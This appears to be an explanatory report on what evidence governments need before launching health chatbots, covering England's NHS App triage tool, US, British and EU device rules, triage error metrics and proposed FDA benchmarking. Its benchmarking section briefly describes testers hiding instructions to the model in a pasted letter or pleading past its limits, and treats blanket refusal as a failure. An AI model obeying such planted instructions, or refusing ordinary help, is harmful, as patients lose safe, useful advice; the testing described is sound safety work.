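# Evidence standards for public-sector health chatbots before launch

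## What government health chatbots do and how their errors are counted

A health chatbot is software that holds text or voice conversations with the public about health. Companies have offered such tools for years, and governments and public health services now do too. Most older ones are symptom checkers, which ask fixed questions or apply statistical rules, then list possible conditions, advise where to seek care, or both. Newer ones often run on a language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text and writes a new answer each time, so two people who type the same question can get different answers.

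A chatbot can understate or overstate how urgently someone needs care. It may tell someone having a heart attack to rest at home, or send someone with a cold to a crowded emergency department. Before launching one, a health service has to decide what evidence it needs, and that depends on what the chatbot does.

### Four jobs

The simplest job for a health chatbot is to give general information, such as how long flu lasts or which vaccines a baby needs at two months. The provider has to show that the answers are correct, current and complete enough not to mislead, which graders can check one answer at a time. The Government of Canada (2025) published accuracy figures for AI Answers, a chatbot that draws its answers from dozens of government institutions and has custom instructions for ten of them, including Health Canada. It took 7,851 questions over three trials. Experts evaluated 30% of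 them, and reported accuracy rose from 94% in the first trial to 96.7% in the third. The chatbot also answers questions about tax and immigration, among other subjects, so these figures are weak evidence of how accurate its health answers are.

A chatbot may also direct people to a service. In July 2026 the Indian state of Tamil Nadu launched one on WhatsApp that lets patients register and book outpatient appointments at government hospitals, according to The Pioneer's *CM launches WhatsApp Chatbot for TN hospitals* (2026). The evidence needed for this use is mostly administrative. It must show that the clinic exists, is open, accepts the patient and receives the booking. Mistakes cause wasted journeys and sometimes dangerous delays, but staff can find many of them by checking the directory.

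Triage advice, which recommends a level of care and how soon to get it, is harder to test. The tool might recommend an emergency department now, a doctor this week, a pharmacy, or self-care. Testers first need a reference standard, which is a judgment or outcome that establishes the right level of care for each of a large set of cases. They then count how often the tool's advice differs from that standard and whether it is too urgent or not urgent enough. Emergencies are a small share of what people ask about, so a test built from ordinary queries may contain too few to show how well the tool handles them.

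Some chatbots also suggest diagnoses. Testers check whether the true condition is among the suggestions and how high it ranks. A good score on this test does not show that the tool judges urgency well. A tool that mistakes a clot in the lung for a heart attack gives the wrong diagnosis but the right advice, because both conditions need an ambulance. Another tool might correctly identify asthma but can still fail badly if it does not detect that the user is too breathless to finish a sentence.

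Real products combine these jobs. Digital Marketplace, the British government's catalogue of software for public bodies, lists Visiba Triage, which takes the patient's history, gives clinicians an urgency rating and adds possible diagnoses with a probability for each. Users can also move a chatbot from one job to another. Someone who asks an information chatbot about the side effects of ibuprofen may then mention that their stools have turned black, which can mean internal bleeding. The chatbot is now judging urgency, whether or not its makers planned for it. Some of these jobs can also make the software a medical device in law, but the jobs need different proof whatever the software's legal status.

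### The triage tool in England's NHS App

The largest current plan is for the NHS App, the official app of England's National Health Service. In early July 2026 NHS England, which runs the service, announced that it would speed up the rollout of an AI triage tool in the app. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool adapts its questions to the patient's replies. It then directs the patient to a GP (family doctor), a pharmacy, A&E (the hospital emergency department), a community service or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians so they can decide which patients to see first. The tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within twelve months and all app users by April 2028.

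Choosing between A&E and self-care means judging how urgent a person's needs are, so a tool that makes this choice needs the evidence required for assessing urgency. This applies even though NHS England describes the task as getting people to the right service, which sounds like what a directory does.

Published descriptions of the tool do not make clear whether a clinician reviews every case. HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026), drawing on the NHS's own Transformation Directorate, reports that the tool may ask for photos and writes a summary, which a clinician reviews before the practice contacts the patient by phone or text message with the next steps. It also places the first 200,000 patients in London. NHS England says that the tool "either directs them to the most appropriate service" or informs clinicians, which could mean that no clinician reviews some patients'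 cases. A clinician who reads every case may catch an emergency the tool missed, provided the summary contains the right facts and is read in time, but there is no such check when the app sends a patient straight to self-care.

The rollout is based on a trial at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients across four sites. NHS England reported that the number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29% while patient satisfaction held steady. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) noted that nobody had independently published the figure. NHS England also left larger gaps in the evidence. According to *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, in the GP publication Pulse, it had not disclosed how many patients used the tool, whether demand had just moved from the telephone to online requests, or whether the practice's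 total workload fell.

Even with those details, the 29% would be a measure of access. A phone queue shrinks when people use the app instead, whether or not the app gives them the right advice. The announcement includes no accuracy figure or count of missed emergencies, and it does not name the supplier. The government had promised more. In October 2025 a health minister, Zubir Ahmed (2025), told Parliament in the written answer *NHS: Artificial Intelligence* that the work would follow "stringent clinical safety standards" and include rigorous evaluation of health outcomes as well as operational impact. The NHS may have such an evaluation, but patients and outside researchers cannot assess it until it is published.

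Two outside evaluations are under way, and neither looks likely to close the gap by itself. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026) sets out a nine-month study of AI triage at first contact with the NHS. The team expects to finish by the end of January 2027, about halfway through the first year of expansion. They will review the literature, interview patients and staff, hold workshops and draft a framework for monitoring such tools. This should be useful to whoever runs the rollout, but the design will not produce an error rate for the NHS App tool. The paper reports that most existing research concerns hospitals, and that the research on first contact often deals with "hypothesised (rather than evidenced) benefits".

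The other study is at the Sussex practice, where the University of Oxford is working with the company Visiba on a system called Intelligent Navigation. Patients reach it through the NHS App, and it adds information from their medical records to the symptoms they describe. NHS England has not confirmed that this is the tool it is rolling out. The project runs until August 2027. The University of Oxford lists its outcomes as waiting times, continuity of care and value for money, but does not list missed emergencies. Visiba's lead on the project said that the work may in the longer term make it possible to automate some pathways for some groups of patients. If that happens, results from a period when clinicians checked every case will no longer describe the service patients get.

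### Two other public tools

The World Health Organization's S.A.R.A.H. (Smart AI Resource Assistant for Health) is an information chatbot, launched as a prototype in April 2024. It is an animated figure that uses generative AI to talk with users in eight languages about healthy habits and mental health. It is not meant to judge how urgent a symptom is. But a user who came to talk about stress may mention chest pain, so a sensible test of an information chatbot includes some conversations that turn into emergencies halfway through.

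Australia's Healthdirect symptom checker is closer to the NHS tool. Healthdirect Australia, which the country's governments fund, asks users about their symptoms online and advises them directly on what to do next, from calling an ambulance to looking after themselves at home. The organisation also runs a telephone line staffed by nurses, but as a check on the tool's advice, it helps only users who doubt that advice.

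### What changes when a government is the provider

Government backing gives health advice an authority that a commercial app has to earn. On September 29, 2026, the White House launched America.gov, a chatbot advertised as giving "simple answers only from official government sources". The same day, the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said that AI could give patients a second opinion better informed than any doctor in the country. Céline Gounder, a physician and CBS News correspondent, asked the chatbot 37 questions on subjects including autism and vaccines, and found both right and wrong answers (*I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*). An official source gives some assurance of where an answer comes from but does not make it correct, and users who trust the source have less reason to check elsewhere.

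An error rate that would cause a few bad outcomes at one practice would cause a great many in a national tool. Three in four people in England have the NHS App, and 27% of the population, or more than 15 million of some 58 million people, use it every month, according to NHS Digital's *The NHS App from digital front door to lifelong companion*. A fault in a national tool also recurs for every patient who describes the same symptom in the same way, whereas receptionists at thousands of practices make different mistakes on different days.

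Patients cannot easily switch to another service, either. NHS England says that people will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways, which is an important safeguard, but for many people the alternative to the app is the phone queue it was meant to relieve. The government has also pledged to make the app a "full front door" to the health service by 2028, a promise that Full Fact's *Is the government on track to make the NHS App* is tracking. Patients do not choose the software, and the tool they see as part of the NHS may come from different companies in different towns. NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App* describes a different product, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, which was already open to more than one million patients through the same app.

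Finally, a public service has to work for everyone it covers. A company can release an app just for English speakers who are good with phones, but a national health service is also responsible for patients who speak little English, cannot see the screen well, have no stable internet connection or find it hard to describe their symptoms. Shaw and colleagues describe researchers' worry about a "digital inverse care law", under which digital access helps confident users most and leaves behind people who already face several disadvantages. They add that confident users also struggle with forms that time out or follow an illogical order. The Intelligent Navigation project will have a trained receptionist go through the system for patients who cannot use it, which helps with access but does not show whether the advice is equally safe for them. Aymn Alamoudi, a researcher at the University of Manchester,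 found almost no safety data on AI triage in general practice broken down by patient group.

The British public seems to want evidence that AI health tools work before they launch. In a survey by the Health Foundation, a think tank, 49% of respondents were willing to use the NHS App feature. Pulse also reported survey results in which 72% of respondents wanted strong evidence requirements for AI tools in healthcare even if these slowed the rollout, and seven in ten preferred to have a human check the output even if that took longer.

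### Counting the errors

Four main terms describe how accurately a chatbot judges urgency. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the case needs, and over-triage is advice more urgent than it needs. Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the chatbot sends to emergency care. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it does not send there.

Take 100 invented cases. Ten need an emergency department, 30 need a doctor and 60 need only self-care. Two invented tools, A and B, give advice on all of them:

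| Care the case needs | Cases | A: emergency | A: doctor | A: self-care | B: emergency | B: doctor | B: self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Doctor | 30 | 6 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 12 |
| Self-care | 60 | 2 | 11 | 47 | 0 | 2 | 58 |

Tool A is right in 9 + 24 + 47 = 80 cases and tool B in 5 + 17 + 58 = 80, so a supplier could truthfully advertise either as 80% accurate. Each makes 20 errors, but tool A under-triages one case and over-triages 19, while tool B under-triages 17 and over-triages three. Tool A sends nine of the ten emergencies to emergency care, a sensitivity of 90%. Tool B sends only five, a sensitivity of 50%, and tells two of the other five people to look after themselves.

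Tool B has higher specificity. It keeps 89 of the 90 non-emergencies out of the emergency department (99%), while tool A keeps out 82 (91%). Tool A sends 17 people there, eight of whom do not need to go. When emergency departments are already full, those eight lengthen the wait for the other nine. Some services deliberately accept such unnecessary referrals. Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111, England's national urgent-care line, follows fixed rules and may send people to a higher level of care as a precaution when information is limited.

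Sensitivity and specificity measure only how well a tool separates emergencies from all other cases. Tool B told 12 people who needed a doctor to stay at home. One of them might have a lump that turns out to be cancer. Those 12 errors do not change either measure and appear only in a count of under-triage at every level.

Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of cases. A tool that told everybody to stay at home would score 60% on these 100 cases. On a set in which 90 of the 100 cases needed only self-care, it would score 90%, though its sensitivity would still be zero. Sensitivity doesn't rise with the share of self-care cases, but it is calculated only from the emergencies, so with ten of them in the test, a single case changes it by ten percentage points.

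## When advice to patients counts as a medical device

Software can legally be a medical device even if the patient sees only a text box on a phone. The maker of a device must show, or at least formally declare, that it is safe and works as claimed, and for riskier devices an outside body checks the evidence. If a chatbot falls outside the device rules, the health service that launches it must decide what to check. The United States, Great Britain and the European Union have different rules for which software counts as a device, so a chatbot giving the same advice can be regulated as a device in one jurisdiction and treated as ordinary software in another.

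### The US definition and its exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The legal definition covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, so a product's status depends mainly on its intended use. According to the FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a paper for one of the agency's advisory committees, evidence of intended use includes what the responsible company says about the product and how it designs and distributes it. Software that only handles a clinic's administration is likely not a device, and neither is software that encourages healthy living without referring to any disease. A booking chatbot like Tamil Nadu's would probably fall outside the definition.

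Congress narrowed the definition further in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act now exempts some clinical decision support software, which helps people decide about a patient's care. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from sensors such as heart monitors.
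2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, on preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely mainly on the software.

A chatbot for the public fails the third criterion because its user is not a health care professional. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), defines a professional as someone whom a government body has licensed, registered or certified to give care. This includes nurses and pharmacists but not a worried parent. The FDA therefore states that software functions that give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device".

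Software that advises patients also can't meet the fourth criterion, which assumes a trained reader with enough time to check the reasoning. The FDA thinks even doctors lack that time in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions is a device whoever uses it. Its examples include a program that warns staff of a possible stroke or sepsis, and one that uses scan findings and other patient details to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre.

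Putting a nurse between a chatbot and the patient does not always exempt the chatbot from the device rules. For example, the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that recommends a care pathway to a clinician for a patient with chronic low back pain. But if the pain follows an injury and may need immediate treatment, the same kind of software is a device under FDA oversight. A program that analyses a picture of a rash for a medical purpose also does not meet the first criterion, even if the patient took the picture for some other reason.

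The FDA issued this guidance on January 6, 2026. The 2022 version had treated urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion, and the new version moved it to the fourth. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 with a small correction, which removed a mention of urgency left over from the 2022 version. The law firm Covington concluded that the FDA's overall approach to urgent decisions had not changed.

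FDA guidance is not legally binding, and a product that doesn't qualify for an exemption is a device only if it meets the basic definition of one. In the FDA's view, products that give patients recommendations do meet it. A chatbot that only explains how long flu lasts is harder to classify, because it doesn't advise a particular person on what to do.

### The tools that the FDA leaves alone

The FDA does not review every product that legally counts as a device. For many low-risk products, it uses enforcement discretion, meaning that it does not currently intend to enforce the device requirements, including those for clearance or approval before sale. The agency's page of examples lists 19 kinds of software that it treats this way.

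Two of the entries come close to a health chatbot. One covers software that uses "a checklist of common signs and symptoms" to list possible conditions and advise when to consult a professional. The other covers software that uses a symptom questionnaire to recommend the most appropriate type of health care facility. An older symptom checker with fixed questions fits these descriptions well. A third entry covers apps that let a user start a prearranged call to a nurse or the emergency services. An emergency button inside a chatbot may therefore qualify separately from the advice around it. The FDA assesses each function of a product individually, so functions within one chatbot can have different legal positions.

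The FDA wrote in its January guidance that its existing policies continue to apply to software for patients and that it would add examples as such software develops. Covington noted that the agency had announced nothing new on health chatbots or symptom checkers. Earlier drafts of the guidance had proposed enforcement discretion for some consumer tools, but the FDA dropped the proposal from the 2022 version and did not bring it back in 2026.

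### Where a language model falls

Whether a chatbot that runs on a language model fits either description depends partly on its design. If the model only rewords a fixed questionnaire in a friendlier way, and ordinary rules choose the destination, the chatbot is still recognisably a questionnaire that recommends a facility. If users type freely, and the model determines both the next question and where to send them, there is no checklist, and it is hard to call the conversation a questionnaire because each user may get different questions.

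The output may not fit either. Advice to stay at home and take paracetamol does not recommend a facility, yet self-care is among the most common and consequential answers a triage tool gives. A language model also tends to add explanations to its answers. An answer that describes the pain as probably muscular, or suggests a dose, is closer to a diagnosis or a treatment plan.

Other FDA material points towards oversight, though not decisively. Under step 7 of the FDA's *Digital Health Policy Navigator*, an online series of questions for developers, software is likely to need oversight if it analyses a particular patient's information and gives specific outputs or directives for diagnosis or treatment. "Go to the emergency department now" sounds like a directive based on one patient's symptoms, but so does the recommendation of a symptom questionnaire, which the FDA does not oversee. The agency's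 examples for this step, such as radiation therapy planning software, are too unlike a chatbot to settle the question.

The listed tools are left alone because they pose a lower risk to the public, but that reasoning is weaker for a language model. The maker of a fixed questionnaire can follow every branch to its end and have a doctor check each answer. In its 2024 committee paper, the FDA accepted that nobody can reasonably test every input a generative model might receive, and that a slight change of wording can produce a different response.

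In the same paper, the FDA considered an app from the list that asks which herb and which drug a person wants to take together, then reports any interactions described in the literature. The FDA normally leaves such an app alone. If the app used generative AI, however, it might report a false interaction, or go beyond its purpose and direct the patient to a different combination. The FDA concluded that there may be uncertainty about whether generative products fall within its low-risk policies. It also wrote that its oversight focuses on products that give patients a diagnosis or treatment recommendations specific to them. Advice on where to go for care is not obviously either of these, and the paper was for discussion only and created no rule.

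The FDA has not said whether a free-text chatbot that recommends a level of care qualifies for enforcement discretion. Its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI does not settle which functions are devices and which the agency will leave alone, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The software policy behind the list dates from 2022, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. The only dated entry on the list is from August 2016, years before the public had chatbots of this kind.

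New rules may not come soon. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed a draft revision of the software policy among the top priorities for the year that ended in September 2026. Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the priority lists for the following year contain one new draft, on generative AI. The FDA has to take public comment on a draft before making it final.

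The FDA has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that uses generative AI, a spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told the publication that most generative tools on the market avoid FDA regulation by sticking to uses such as administration. The FDA has admitted some generative products to a pilot programme in which companies collect data from real use without first obtaining authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice.

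The lack of an earlier approval may make it harder to use the FDA's largest route to market, known as 510(k), which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. In its 2024 paper, the FDA said a generative device would probably differ technically from a non-generative predecessor in ways that raise new questions about safety. A company that could not show equivalence might need the De Novo route, which the FDA uses for new kinds of device with low to moderate risk.

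### Signposting and diagnosis in Great Britain

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) devotes an appendix to symptom checkers in its guidance *Medical device stand-alone software including apps (including IVDMDs)*. The appendix describes software that uses an algorithm to match symptoms entered by members of the public with conditions, and it notes that some products use AI chatbots to talk to the user.

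In the MHRA's examples, whether software counts as a medical device depends on what it gives the user. A tool may be a device if it picks out some of the conditions that match the symptoms, indicates how likely each one is, or recommends treatment, including first aid. It may also be a device if it lets users filter conditions by severity or by red flag, a symptom that calls for urgent care until a serious cause is ruled out. A tool is unlikely to be a device if it only provides reference information, or if it lists every matching condition in an order unrelated to likelihood, such as alphabetical order.

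Software that "only signposts the user to suitable care" is also unlikely to be a device. The MHRA's examples are telling someone to see a GP or go to A&E. This distinction is odd if the aim is to catch dangerous errors, because choosing between a GP and A&E requires judging urgency. An app that lists likely conditions and lets the user decide where to seek care may be a device, while an app that makes that decision and shows only the destination probably is not.

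The exclusion depends on the word "only", and that restriction is difficult to enforce in a language model. A maker can instruct the model never to name a medical condition, but it may still do so in some conversations. The appendix classifies software by its intended output, so it does not settle how to treat a tool that is meant for signposting but sometimes diagnoses. A supplier who relies on this exclusion should at least be able to show how often the model's output falls outside it.

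A symptom checker that is a device falls into class I, the lowest-risk class, unless it allows direct diagnosis, in which case it falls into class IIa. The MHRA considers that software allows direct diagnosis when it:

- provides the diagnosis by itself
- gives decisive information for making one
- comes with claims that it can do a clinician's diagnostic work or support it.

Even an indicative diagnosis may be enough to put software that lay people use in class IIa. The maker of an ordinary class I device can declare that it meets the rules and register it with the MHRA, but a class IIa device first needs an assessment by an independent organisation approved by the MHRA.

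The published descriptions of the NHS App tool do not settle whether it is a medical device. If it only directs patients to a service, it resembles the signposting that the MHRA excludes from the device rules. NHS England calls it a triage tool, but that does little to settle the question, because the MHRA's list of words typical of symptom checkers includes both "triage" and the much milder "health information". The tool also helps clinicians decide whom to see first, a use that the appendix does not cover. Visiba Triage looks more like the MHRA's examples of devices because it attaches a probability to each possible diagnosis, although it gives that information to clinicians.

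These classes may change. In 2022 the British government said it would revise how device law classifies software, which would move some products out of class I. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. A health service that buys a class I symptom checker now should ask the supplier whether the product could meet the requirements of a higher class.

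### Rule 11 and the AI Act in the European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies software more strictly. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III, the highest, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. An independent organisation, called a notified body, must assess devices in all three classes before they go on sale.

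A literal reading of Rule 11 would put much software in class III, since a wrong decision about many conditions can be fatal. The EU's official guidance is less strict because the class also depends on how strongly the software influences the decision. If a patient's condition is critical, software that makes the diagnosis falls into class III, software that drives the next step falls into IIb, and software that only informs the decision falls into IIa. Under the international framework behind this scheme, triage counts as driving the next step.

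A maker could still argue that advice on where to go is not information for a diagnostic or treatment decision. The argument is weak for emergencies, because a person who stays at home with a heart attack gets neither a diagnosis nor treatment. But the EU has no equivalent of the MHRA's appendix to settle whether tools that only signpost count as devices.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including risk management, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy. A medical device that contains AI is high-risk if a notified body has to assess it. The Act also lists high-risk uses, and one entry covers systems that evaluate emergency calls or prioritise ambulance dispatch, as well as "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This entry plainly covers a program that ranks patients in an emergency department, but it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot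 that people use at home before contacting any emergency service.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. The "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the first date to December 2, 2027 and the second to August 2, 2028. The delay does not affect the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies.

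### One patient with chest pain

A national health service might offer a chatbot built on a language model. A woman types that her chest has felt tight for twenty minutes and that her left arm aches. The chatbot asks whether she is short of breath and whether she has had this before, then tells her to call an ambulance, but doesn't mention any condition.

In the United States, a chatbot that asks a patient two questions about her symptoms and then tells her to call an ambulance is a device on the FDA's reading, because it has given her a recommendation about her own symptoms. It cannot use the exemption for decision support, because she is not a health care professional and the decision is urgent. The FDA also keeps a list of software for which it does not intend to enforce device requirements, and the nearest entry is a questionnaire that recommends a type of facility. The maker would argue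 that telling her to call an ambulance amounts to recommending an emergency department. A sceptic would reply that two questions generated during a conversation are not a questionnaire. The FDA has not said whether the entry covers this case.

In Great Britain the chatbot is unlikely to be a medical device, because it has only directed the patient to care. In the EU it is probably a class IIb device, or class III on a literal reading of Rule 11, and a notified body would have to assess it before launch.

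Small additions to the reply can change its legal position:

| Chatbot's reply | United States | Great Britain | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call an ambulance | Device on the FDA's reading; enforcement unclear | Unlikely to be a device | Probably a device, class IIb or III |
| The same, and this may be a heart attack | Device; FDA oversight more likely | May be a device, possibly class IIa | Probably unchanged |
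| The same, and chew an aspirin while you wait | Device; FDA oversight likely | May be a device, because it recommends treatment | Probably unchanged |

The longer replies may well be better for the patient. Someone who learns that she may be having a heart attack has a stronger reason to call for help, and emergency services often advise aspirin for suspected heart attacks. In Britain, though, a maker who wants to avoid the device rules has an incentive to leave out both the possible diagnosis and the aspirin advice. Because a language model's answers can vary, one chatbot could also give all three replies to the same message on different days.

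If the chatbot had told her to see her doctor next week, the error could have been fatal, but the product's legal status would be the same in all three systems. Regulators classify the product by its purpose, before they know how often its advice is right.

### What legal status guarantees about evidence

Device regulators do not guarantee that anyone has measured the errors of a tool outside the device rules or, in practice, one under the FDA's enforcement discretion. A supplier's claim that its product "does not require FDA approval" may be accurate, but it describes the FDA's view of a type of product and does not mean that the agency has tested this one and found it safe. That view may not cover free-text chatbots.

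Class I status in Britain offers somewhat more assurance, because the maker takes legal responsibility for declaring that the device meets the rules and must keep evidence to support that declaration. But no outside body checks the evidence before launch, and a health service that wants to know the under-triage rate has to request it.

An outside assessment by the FDA, a British approved body or an EU notified body is worth much more because someone with access to the maker's files has examined whether the evidence supports the claims. But the assessment covers only the product's stated purpose, which may be narrower than the health service's planned use. For example, an assessment of software that suggests diagnoses to doctors does not cover the same software when it sends patients straight to self-care. Buyers should compare the intended purpose in the supplier's documents with their own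 plan, including who reads the advice and whether a clinician sees it first.

The rules described here also set no minimum sensitivity or maximum rate of under-triage for symptom checkers, so two products with the same classification could miss very different shares of heart attacks. In England, tools that are not medical devices can also be subject to the NHS's clinical safety standards and the evidence framework of NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.

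## The evidence that regulators and health services ask for

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published in August 2026, is the fullest official outline of how something like a health chatbot might be tested. It is neither guidance nor policy. The FDA wrote that it was not stating what evidence it will expect from companies, and it left open whether it has the legal power to do what it describes. It has received more than 500 comments with widely varying advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS).

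Formal rules may take years. Covington recalled that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. A health service can use these ideas now, without first deciding whether its chatbot is a medical device.

The FDA had already accepted that nobody can test every input to a generative model. It now also doubts the usual method for software, testing a representative sample, because the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical" (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The agency would instead test a set of abilities in bulk and then confirm the results in conditions closer to real use. Riskier products would need more of both kinds of testing.

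### Where a chatbot sits on the risk grid

The FDA would judge risk on two axes. One describes what the software does, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists its four positions:

- **Informational, non-directive:** the software gives information without pushing the user towards an action, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
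- **Informational, action-directing:** it tells the user to do something, for example in a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- **Action-taking, supervised:** it acts, for instance by prescribing a drug, while a health care professional oversees it.
- **Action-taking, fully autonomous:** it does so with no professional involved.

The other axis rates the harm that could come from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) is the most detailed summary of the FDA's examples, published by Innolitics, a consultancy that sells regulatory work to makers of such devices. By its account, advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain ranks high, even though the software only provides information. Among products that act alone,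 prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat carries less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

The FDA did not place government chatbots on the grid, but its examples suggest these positions for the four jobs:

| Job | Activity | Consequences of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Non-directive | Usually limited |
| Directing people to a service | Non-directive if it gives an address; action-taking if it books | Usually limited, sometimes a dangerous delay |
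| Triage advice | Action-directing | Severe in an emergency |
| Suggesting diagnoses | Non-directive if it lists possibilities; action-taking if it assigns a diagnosis | Anywhere from limited to severe |

A maker could not move a product down the grid by relabelling it, and adding "talk to your doctor" to a firm instruction would not make it less directive. The FDA would also assess how conversations realistically develop, because a chat that begins with information can end with an instruction. If a user asks about ibuprofen and then mentions black stools, the chatbot moves from the safest corner of the grid to one of the more dangerous parts within two messages. A health service should therefore place its chatbot on the grid according to the riskiest conversation it can reasonably expect, whatever the tool is for.

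Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation expert at a law firm, pointed out that the grid resembles ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, which weighs the probability of harm against its severity. Lenz (2026) explained in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the activity axis then represents probability, since harm becomes more likely as oversight decreases. This works poorly for software that talks to the public. A program that drafts a prescription for a doctor to approve sits further along the axis than a chatbot that tells someone to stay at home, but the doctor can stop a bad prescription, while nobody checks the chatbot's advice.

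The FDA's partial remedy is to consider moving patient-facing functions up the consequences axis, because patients often cannot tell that an output is wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a tool is not riskier just because a patient uses it. It argues that the risk depends on whether there are safeguards between the output and the decision. This is fair for a tool that collects information for a later appointment, but the same test puts a public triage chatbot near the top of the grid, because the user can act on the advice immediately, without review.

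The Chamber's complaint that the FDA gave no objective criteria for placing a product on its grid is harder to answer. The Chamber expects companies to place similar products differently and to design around the boundaries between categories, much as British makers can avoid the device rules by leaving out a diagnosis. Covington also pointed out that the FDA did not say how much evidence each region of the grid would require, or how the regions correspond to its existing device classes.

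Using a language model for the conversation and fixed rules to decide where to send the patient can reduce a chatbot's risk and makes it easier to argue that the service is safe. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 the FDA cleared a product from the company UpDoc in which patients converse with a language model while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. This seems to conflict with the health department's statement to MedTech Dive that the FDA has authorised no generative AI device. The department may not count a product whose clinical decisions come from fixed rules, but neither account explains the difference.

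### Ten abilities to test

The first stage of testing, which the FDA calls benchmarking, involves no patients. Testers put large numbers of prepared cases through the product and grade the results. The agency lists ten elements of benchmarking, and a maker would choose those that suit the product's purpose and risk. Innolitics summarises what the FDA would want to test in each, and the tests of a government chatbot below are based on that summary.

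One of the three safety elements, *Safety-critical recognition and escalation*, covers whether the chatbot detects an emergency and directs the user to help (escalation). A tester might complain of tiredness, answer four questions, then mention crushing chest pain. The result would include how many more messages the chatbot sends before it tells the tester to call an ambulance, and whether it gives false reassurance before then. The FDA would count both missed emergencies and false alarms, so a chatbot could not pass by sending everyone to hospital.

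*Scope maintenance and boundary adherence* covers whether the chatbot stays within its intended role. Testers would try to talk it out of its limits, for example by pleading for an antibiotic dose for a sick child because the surgery is closed, or by hiding instructions to the model in a pasted letter. Refusing too much also counts as a failure, because an information chatbot that answers every question with "ask your GP" avoids unsafe answers but doesn't help anyone.

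False confidence is itself a safety failure under *calibration, uncertainty and clinical deferral*. Testers could ask about a vaccination schedule that changed last month, or a treatment on which specialists disagree. They could also describe a stomach ache in five words and check whether the chatbot says it needs more information.

Another four elements concern clinical proficiency. *Clinical knowledge and task fidelity* is the closest to an ordinary exam and covers current guidelines, drug interactions and groups of patients who need different advice. For example, a government chatbot's answers should reflect that ibuprofen is a poor choice late in pregnancy. *Information gathering and analysis* concerns the questions the chatbot asks. If a user reports a bad headache, the chatbot should find out whether the pain came on suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, before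 concluding that it is a migraine.

*Quantitative and measurement analysis* covers doses, unit conversions and implausible values. For example, a parent may type that a child's temperature is 104 without saying it is in Fahrenheit. That is a high fever of 40°C, but it would be an impossible value if the chatbot treated it as Celsius. *Communication and comprehension* includes whether people with limited reading skills can follow the advice, whether the wording is coercive, and whether it encourages automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine over one's own judgement. This is the only element in the group that graders can't assess by comparing the answer with a guideline, because it depends on the reader.

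The two elements on generalisability matter especially for language models and national services. For *robustness, reliability and reproducibility*, testers repeat the same case, reword it, change the order of the facts and place it within a long conversation. Finding an occasional failure can take many repetitions. Suppose a chatbot responds correctly to a particular description of a heart attack 95% of the time, and each reply is independent of the last. A tester who sends the message once has a 5% chance of seeing a failure. With ten tries, the chance of seeing at least one rises to 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and it takes 59 tries to reach 95%.

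*Subgroup performance* is how a chatbot's results compare across demographic groups, dialects, accents and levels of literacy. An average over all users can hide a serious fault that affects one of these groups. Testers could describe the same stroke symptoms in fluent English, in the English of a new learner, and with the spelling of someone who left school at 14.

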